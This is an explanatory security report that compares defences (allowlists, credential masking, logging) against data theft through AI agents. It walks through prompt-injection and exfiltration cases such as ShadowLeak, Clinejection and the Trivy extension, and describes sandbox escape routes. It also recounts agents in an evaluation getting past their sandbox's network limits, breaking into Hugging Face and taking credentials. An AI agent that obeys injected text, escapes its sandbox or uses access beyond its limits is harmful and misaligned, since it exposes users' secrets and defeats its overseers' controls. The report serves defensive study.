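Google's Antigravity restricted its browser tool to a list of sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read the requests that arrive there. PromptArmor reported this in November 2025. At the time, Google listed data theft through the browser agent as a known issue that it was working to fix.

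The four cases need different repairs:

| Product | Why the permitted destination served the attacker | Repair that addresses the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's code sandbox and Cowork | Anyone can upload files to their own Anthropic account | Accept only the customer's account |
| Agentforce | Anyone could buy the expired domain | Remove the domain and keep checking who owns the others |
| Superhuman | Google Forms shares a domain with Google Docs | Permit narrower paths, or load no outside images |
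| Antigravity | The site shows its users every request they receive | Remove the site from the list |

Masking would have helped most in Antigravity, where the attack took the user's AWS keys along with some code. Antigravity's file tools refused to open the file that held the keys, but Gemini read it with a shell command, so masking would have had to cover shell commands as well as the file tools. In the other products, the attacker took conversations, documents, customer records and emails, which credential masking leaves readable. Tokenization would have hidden only the names and numbers that a detector recognized.

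### Permitted services that contact other servers

On October 12, 2026, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in Vercel Sandbox that an attacker can exploit without controlling any site on the allowlist. As Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to a permitted server, which would then contact the attacker's server. The sandbox never connected to the attacker's server directly, but anything the code could read was at risk.

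Certificates can contain web addresses where a server looks up further information, such as whether the issuer has canceled the certificate. AIR's method presumably relies on such a lookup.

Vercel told AIR that it needed time because it didn't yet know how to fix the problem. No fix seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The problem is hard to fix because the leaking request starts on another company's server, so Vercel's firewall can act only on the earlier connection to that server. For most permitted sites, the firewall reads the host name and lets the encrypted connection through.

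Vercel's firewall can terminate TLS for selected sites and open its own connection to the server. A certificate that the sandbox presented while setting up the first connection would not normally carry over to the second, so terminating TLS would probably close the route for those sites. AIR's research would have to confirm that the certificate travels this way. Operators of the permitted servers could also restrict which addresses their machines contact while checking certificates.

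Code in the sandbox can't steal a credential that Vercel's firewall adds, even with the certificate flaw, but source code and customer files would still be exposed.

#### Previews and images in messages

Link previews also leak data through a permitted service, because the messaging app makes the request. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* tested this with OpenClaw and found that the leak stopped after the user switched off previews in OpenClaw's Telegram settings. Protection therefore depended on each user finding that setting.

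PromptArmor also set up a public test site where people can check whether their combination of agent and messaging app leaks data. The site records each preview request and the data it carried. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to let developers turn off previews for individual channels, which would remove the leak without affecting conversations between people.

In one of PromptArmor's examples, the preview request contained a name and an API key. If both had been masked, the attacker would have received placeholders instead, unless a program restored the real values before posting the message.

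Credential masking is harder to apply to a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent for office work. In May 2026, Willison described how the agent could email its own user without approval. The message could include images from outside servers, so opening it triggered a request to the attacker's server. That request could carry a OneDrive link that let the attacker download a file without logging in. Willison mentions no fix.

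Such a link is a credential, but OneDrive creates it while the agent is working, so it is not on any list of secrets the developer prepared in advance. A masking program would have to recognize the link in OneDrive's response and replace it before the model reads it. Blocking external images in messages the agent writes is simpler and addresses the cause.

### Traffic that the filter missed or misread

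Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore includes a Code Interpreter, which runs code that an AI agent writes. AWS advertised its Sandbox mode as giving "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust, a security company, found that code in this mode could still send DNS lookups to the public internet, which was enough to carry data out and bring commands in. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) gives most of the history:

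| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1, 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| November 1, 2025 | AWS deploys a fix, which it withdraws by November 17 |
| December 23, 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| March 16, 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes |
| April 7, 2026 | Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 publishes research on the same kind of leak |
| April 15, 2026 | AWS closes the route |

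AWS said DNS lookups were enabled because the sandbox needs them to reach S3, Amazon's storage service. But reaching S3 only requires looking up Amazon's domain names, not ones an attacker controls. The fix is to check each name against the allowlist before sending the lookup, as Vercel's firewall does.

Apart from a short-lived fix, AWS left the route open for more than six months after the private report. It closed the route 30 days after BeyondTrust published its findings. The timing suggests that publicity influenced AWS, although Unit 42's research appeared in between.

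Before closing the route, AWS had pointed customers who wanted full control to VPC mode, which runs the agent inside the customer's own private network. Gebala, in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, reports that this mode still leaks DNS lookups. The reason may be that a private network doesn't block hostile domain names until someone adds a rule to do so, since BeyondTrust advises customers in VPC mode to set up a DNS firewall as well.

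Docker's sandboxes for agents had the same flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12039* (June 2026) credits Sophie Lemos with finding that Docker didn't apply its allowlist to DNS lookups. The flaw affected versions from 0.13.0 until 0.33.0 fixed it.

#### Two readings of one name

A filter can also check the right traffic but misinterpret it. Guan's *Second Time, Same Sandbox* describes two such flaws in Claude Code's sandbox. In the earlier one, CVE-2025-66479, a setting meant to allow no domains allowed all of them. In the later one, code in the sandbox could put an unexpected character into a host name. The filter then matched the name to a permitted wildcard, such as any Google subdomain, while the program that made the connection interpreted it as a blocked host.

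The later flaw can be exploited only if the allowlist contains a wildcard, so the shop's list of three exact names would not have been vulnerable. A more general fix is to parse the hostname once, reject it if it contains invalid characters, and use the result for both the check and the connection.

Masking a credential would have kept it from leaving the sandbox in each of these products. It would not have restored the missing network boundary, so the sandbox could still have sent out every file the agent could read.

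#### How researchers reached AgentCore's cloud credentials

In September 2026, BeyondTrust disclosed another AgentCore flaw, in a function that installs Python packages. Sergio Garcia of BeyondTrust found that a crafted package name could run additional commands in the Code Interpreter because the command shell treated part of the name as an instruction (Smith, 2026, *A Package Name Was All It Took*).

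A customer can give the interpreter an execution role, which is a set of permissions for using other AWS services. Code in the sandbox can obtain temporary credentials for that role, and Garcia's commands collected them. BeyondTrust's earlier article says that Sonrai Security had taken such credentials from the local address where a cloud machine gets information about itself.

AWS needed two attempts to repair the function:

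1. The original check rejected a few dangerous characters but missed another. AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) describes this as an incomplete blocklist.
2. Version 1.6.1, released in April 2026, accepted only text shaped like a package name, but the pattern was too loose and Garcia got around it.
3. Version 1.18.1, released in July, quotes the name so that the shell can't interpret it as a command. It also has a stricter pattern.

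The last version addresses the cause because it no longer depends on predicting every harmful name. If developers can't upgrade, AWS (2026) tells them not to pass untrusted or model-written text to the function.

The flaw matters most in an application that lets the agent choose packages but not write its own code. An agent that can already run any command in the interpreter could presumably request the role's credentials without exploiting the flaw.

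The damage an attacker can do depends on the role's permissions. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter kit could read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to its database tables and stored secrets. Restricting the role to the one bucket a task needs would have limited the damage from both the package flaw and the DNS leak.

Ordinary masking of environment variables doesn't cover these credentials, because AWS issues them while the sandbox is running. To keep them out of the sandbox, a proxy would have to hold the role's credentials and sign the agent's requests. Injected code could still use the role through that proxy.

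### Requests made on the provider's servers

The shop's proxy can filter only the requests that pass through it. ChatGPT's Deep Research, which gathers material and writes reports, runs on OpenAI's servers and can read a user's connected mailbox. Gabi Nakibly, Zvika Babo and Maor Uziel of the security firm Radware found that a hostile email could make Deep Research send private data from those servers to an attacker's address. Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak.

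In the ShadowLeak attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the user only had to ask for a summary of recent email. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, the demonstration took an employee's name and address from Gmail. The researchers said the same method could reach contracts, meeting notes and customer records in other connected services. The malicious email posed as a message about a company restructuring, and it appears to be the example OpenAI later used to explain social engineering.

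Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw, and marked the report as resolved on September 3. The Record doesn't report what OpenAI changed.

The request to the attacker went out from OpenAI's network, so the customer's firewall could not have blocked or recorded it, even with a stricter allowlist. Nakibly and Babo call such thefts nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. The control has to run where the request starts, as OpenAI's check for already public addresses does. Without such a control, the customer can remove the channel only by disconnecting the mailbox or turning off web access.

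The customer couldn't easily add masking either, because the mailbox connects directly to OpenAI's service. OpenAI could replace personal details in the email with tokens on its own servers before the model reads it. That would have protected the employee's name and address if the detector had found them and OpenAI had refused to restore them in URLs.

Cowork has a related gap. Pluto Security points out that web search bypasses all three layers of network control around Cowork's virtual machine. A search query goes to a search service rather than directly to an attacker, so the gap alone isn't equivalent to ShadowLeak. But an administrator who reads the virtual machine's short list of permitted domains could wrongly conclude that the list covers everything the agent does online.

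A customer may also fail to find the hostile text afterward. Ayush Paul made Claude's web_fetch tool spell out a user's details by following links on a site. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person who opened the same page in a browser would have seen nothing suspicious. Anthropic had apparently found the flaw before Paul reported it, and has since fixed it.

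### When the proxy gives away the credential

Masking also relies on assumptions that can be false. Docker's sandboxes hold only placeholders for API keys, but Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, published by Peyton Kennedy on November 30, 2026, describes a way to obtain the real keys. The attack uses a kit, a packaged agent configuration that a developer can get from a third party.

When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the developer's API key. It didn't check them again on later runs, so the kit's author could release a harmless version, wait for approval and then send an update that directed requests to another server. Docker's proxy would insert the real key without asking again. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic.

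The flaw first appeared in version 0.43.0, and Docker fixed it in 0.55.0, released on the day Kennedy published. Users have to install the update themselves. SC Media also advises them to review earlier approvals and to replace their keys if they see suspicious activity.

The theft doesn't require a prompt injection, because the attacker controls the configuration rather than the model's input. Claude Code prevents a similar theft by rejecting mask entries from a project's settings. An approval should cover a specific set of destinations and expire if that set changes. SecureClaw's fingerprints apply the same principle to individual requests.

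In this case, an administrator could protect the masked credential by keeping a separate egress allowlist that the kit couldn't change. The proxy would then block the connection to the attacker's server before inserting a key.

#### Credentials that arrive from outside

Daytona, which rents out sandboxes, exposed login credentials carried by requests that customers' programs sent into a sandbox. Its proxy passed the credentials into the sandbox, where code with administrator rights could steal them. An attacker could then use them to access the organization's other sandboxes and their files.

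Daytona received the report in April at 16:00 UTC and had deployed a fix everywhere by 20:44 (Daytona, 2026). The proxy now removes the header containing the credential before the request enters the sandbox. An outbound allowlist wouldn't remove the credential, nor would masking the sandbox's environment variables, because the credential wasn't stored in them.

BeyondTrust found that commands hidden in unchecked input to OpenAI's Codex could steal GitHub tokens from the environment where Codex worked. MEA Tech Watch's *AI Coding Agent Flaw Exposed* reports that OpenAI has fixed all the reported issues. If the environment had held a placeholder instead of the real token, the stolen value would have been useless elsewhere.

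### Why missing evidence of attacks proves little

Radware saw no sign that anyone had exploited ShadowLeak. AIR found no evidence of attacks on Vercel Sandbox but said it couldn't rule them out, and the flaw seems to have existed for a long time. This is only weak evidence that no data was stolen, because many of these routes leave nothing unusual in the logs.

Anthropic says that after an agent follows hostile text from a tool, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. Daytona says use of its leaked credential would have looked like ordinary activity, because the service accepted it as a normal login. Docker's logs didn't show that the proxy had added a key to a request, so even a developer who checked them regularly could have missed the theft.

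Better records would reveal some of these thefts. For a masked credential, the proxy can record which key it inserted and which server received it, without recording the key itself. For a shared service such as Anthropic's API, the record must also include the account, because the host name is the same whether the file goes to the customer's account or the attacker's.

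## Incidents and field measurements

Cline, a company that makes an open-source coding agent, was the victim of one of the best-documented credential thefts through an AI agent. The theft probably began with hostile text in a GitHub issue, as in the online shop example.

### How Cline lost a publishing token

In December 2025, Cline set up a Claude-based agent to sort and answer issues filed in its public repository. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run shell commands while analyzing it. Cline compares this to giving every GitHub user access to its shell.

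The issue agent could read the repository, write in issues and use a key for Anthropic's API. It didn't have the most important secret, the token for publishing Cline's packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software. That token belonged to a separate job that built a release every night. But both jobs shared a GitHub cache, which keeps files between runs. The issue agent's commands could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would later run them with access to the token.

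The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and tested it on a copy of the repository. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), he reports that Claude Opus 4.5 obeyed the hostile issue title in every attempt, without giving the number of attempts. The two accounts together give this history:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 21, 2025 | Cline adds the issue agent |
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately and gets no answer |
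| January 31 to February 3 | Release jobs fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| February 9 | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials |
| February 10 | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to hold working tokens |
| February 11 | Cline tells Khan that all the old tokens are dead |
| February 17 | Someone publishes an altered version of Cline with the npm token |

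Cline had deleted the wrong npm token. It had checked npm's management page, which showed no active tokens although the stolen one still worked.

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, on users' machines. Cline found no other change and says nobody accessed user data. The package was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites the grith.ai blog's count of about 4,000 downloads, but automated systems rather than developers may have made some of them.

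The token was certainly stolen, because someone used it, but how the attacker got in is less certain. The grith.ai blog states that the attacker injected a prompt through an issue title, and *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* adds that the attacker had found Khan's test before he published it. Khan more cautiously calls the issue agent the most obvious path but not a proven one.

Neither Cline nor Khan identifies the server that received the token. An allowlist around the issue agent might not have prevented the attack, because Khan's test fetched its code from GitHub and the cache belongs to GitHub too. An allowlist around the release job could have stopped the token from going directly to an attacker's server.

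Masking the issue agent's credentials would have protected only the Anthropic key. In the release job, masking would have kept the npm token secret, but the altered files could still have published a package through the proxy while the job ran.

Cline removed the agent and stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also switched to a publishing method that needs no long-lived npm token, so an attacker would no longer find one to steal.

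### The attacks on GitHub workflows in February 2026

Ten days after the altered Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the automated workflows of other projects. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* lists seven targeted repositories, including ones owned by Microsoft and Datadog. The attacker used OpenClaw, an AI agent, to find victims, so the agent was mainly the attacker's tool rather than a hijacked assistant.

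The campaign included one attempted prompt injection, against a Claude-based workflow in the repository ambient-code/platform. According to a timeline by Orca Security, that attempt was detected and blocked. At least three other attacks succeeded through ordinary flaws, such as workflows that ran code from a stranger's proposed change. BoostSecurity and Orca sell security products for software development or the cloud, but this result doesn't support the more alarming view of AI.

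One of the successful attacks hit Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The attacker stole an access token through a misconfigured workflow and took control of the repository, according to Aviatrix, which sells network security. A tampered Trivy extension for the code editor VS Code later carried the prompt injection, hidden prompts that instructed any AI coding agent on the user's computer to inspect the machine and send its findings out through GitHub.

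According to Robert's blog post on the case, the second tampered version was meant to make the agent write a report and push it to a repository with GitHub's own command-line program. A hostname allowlist that includes GitHub would have let the report through. Masking would have replaced any listed credentials in the report with placeholders, but the program could still have logged in and uploaded the rest. A proxy that only allows pushes to the repository the agent is working on, like the one in Claude Code on the web, would have refused the upload.

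The extension was available for about 34 hours. Robert found no public repository with the name the prompts specified, so there is no confirmed theft from its users. Private or already deleted repositories would not have shown up.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

When AIR disclosed the flaw in Vercel Sandbox, its co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that companies could have small "Hugging Face" incidents with their own agents. AIR sells AI security, so it benefits from the comparison. The comparison fits the route the agents used, but the Hugging Face incident didn't start with an outsider's prompt injection.

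Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, describes an intrusion by a swarm of AI agents. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their code, collected cloud credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had accessed some internal datasets and service credentials, but it didn't know who ran them.

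*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's models were taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and searched other companies' systems for the answers. An internal research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

The agents' sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service could reach the internet to download packages, and the agents used it to send other requests. OpenAI had restricted the sandboxes but evidently not where the package service could connect. Restricting the sandbox's direct connections was also not enough in Vercel Sandbox, where a permitted server could contact the attacker's.

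The agents found 14 working Hugging Face credentials with write access exposed on the public internet. Masking secrets inside OpenAI's sandboxes would not have hidden those. The agents then exploited unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and took production credentials from servers in four regions. Keeping those credentials in a broker would have made them harder to copy, but the agents gained administrator-level access to some clusters and might also have reached the broker.

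Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol exposed some private evaluation data by copying it into a public Hugging Face dataset. OpenAI also found that agents didn't consistently distrust goals they received from other agents. A message from one agent could therefore work like a prompt injection on another, even without a human attacker.

OpenAI had several warnings. The dates come from its own account, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Fortune (2026):

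| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package service | An internal team saw some of the forbidden access |
| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package service | An alert led staff to the agents, but they let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–8 | Overloaded the service, then regained internet access after the repair | Rebuilt the service and removed exposed credentials |
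| July 10–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Didn't connect its agents to the intrusion |
| July 17 | Continued attacking OpenAI's internal network | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster | Investigated an alert, found the link and disclosed it |

The link was discovered 55 days after the first unintended internet access. OpenAI had monitoring tools, a security team and records of the agents' reasoning. A small company whose agent leaks one file would probably have far fewer resources for investigating the leak.

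### Secrets exposed with no attacker

Agents also expose secrets during ordinary work. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code and chooses "Don't ask again", the program saves the command in a settings file. If the command contains a password, the password is saved too, and the developer may later publish the file with the project.

Apiiro, which sells security for AI agents, searched public GitHub repositories for such files. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in local settings files and another 1,160 in shared settings, project histories and saved chats. InfoQ's figures add up to 2,282, so the two totals probably reflect different categories or rules for duplicates.

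Masking would prevent many of these leaks, because the agent would write a placeholder into the command and the file would save the placeholder instead of the password. It wouldn't help if the developer had typed the password into the chat. An allowlist wouldn't stop these leaks, since publishing the project on GitHub is normal work that it would permit.

*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, November 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed live passwords. The assistant reported leaking production passwords and credentials for a personnel system after reading whole configuration files in ten sessions. The case appears to be connected with AI Scout, a product of the network security company NordLayer, which has an interest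 in showing that agents need supervision.

Here the missing control was masking or removal of the variables, which works only for those the developer remembers to list.

Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reports that, according to Glow, coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public repositories. Some showed customer records or unreleased features. Text masking wouldn't have caught this exposure, because a program that replaces email addresses in text leaves the same addresses readable in a screenshot.

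### How many secrets are within reach

The largest counts of exposed secrets come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding them. These figures are from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026):

| Where GitGuardian looked | What it found |
|---|---|
| Public GitHub commits in 2025 | 28,649,024 new secrets |
| Configuration files for MCP tool servers | 24,008 different secrets |
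| Public repositories | 5.6% contain at least one secret |
| Internal repositories | 32.2% contain at least one secret |
| Machines hit by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that stole developers' secrets | 44% held more than ten secrets |
| Exposed secrets that worked in 2022 | 64% still worked four years later |

The figure for internal repositories is more relevant to agents than the most quoted figure, 28.6 million, which covers secrets that anyone can read without hijacking an agent. Coding agents work inside internal repositories, and masking an environment variable doesn't hide a password written in the source code.

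The figures for compromised machines come closest to measuring what an injected agent could steal, because they count the secrets that hostile software found there. The groups in GitGuardian's chart total 6,943 machines, of which 405 held more than 100 secrets. A developer with that many secrets will easily leave one unmasked. But 59% of the machines were build servers rather than developers' own computers, and all of them had already been compromised, so they aren't a random sample.

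GitGuardian (2026) notes in its announcement of the report that the MCP files often contain secrets because the instructions for many tool servers tell users to put them there. About 14% of the secrets found in these files are PostgreSQL connection strings, which are among the harder values to mask.

GitGuardian found secrets in about 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% across public GitHub, according to SecurityBrief. This doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because its users may be less experienced or may build more programs that need API keys. GitGuardian says the leaks may reflect human mistakes.

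The reported growth depends on the counting method. GitGuardian reports a 34% increase in 2025, from about 21 million secrets in 2024 according to its new chart. Its earlier total for 2024, cited by Kenney and colleagues, was 23,770,171, which would make the increase only 21%. The company seems to have revised its count. Kenney and colleagues list several choices that can change such totals, including which secrets the detectors recognize and how they treat duplicates. They also point out that finding a secret doesn't show that it worked or that anyone used it.

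### Thefts and defenses that go uncounted

Public incidents overrepresent attackers who do something visible. Cline learned that its token was still active when someone used it to publish a package. A thief who had only read private files might have gone undetected.

Blocked attacks are also underreported. The failed injection against ambient-code/platform became public because investigators were already studying the other attacks from the same account. When a proxy refuses a strange request, the only record is usually a line in a private log. Without the number of attempts, these cases can't show how often injections succeed or how many thefts the controls prevent.

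Counts of exposed secrets also don't measure how many organizations restrict agent egress or keep credentials out of agent environments. A survey could measure this, but the answers would depend on how the questions were worded. For example, a company that uses GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, whose firewall is on by default, could truthfully answer that it restricts its agents' network access even if its developers also run Claude Code with no sandbox. Researchers would need to ask about each product separately, and whether the restriction covers shell commands, web tools and MCP servers. They would also need to ask whether the agent's commands can read the real credentials, since a company can store its secrets in a vault and still copy them into the sandbox.
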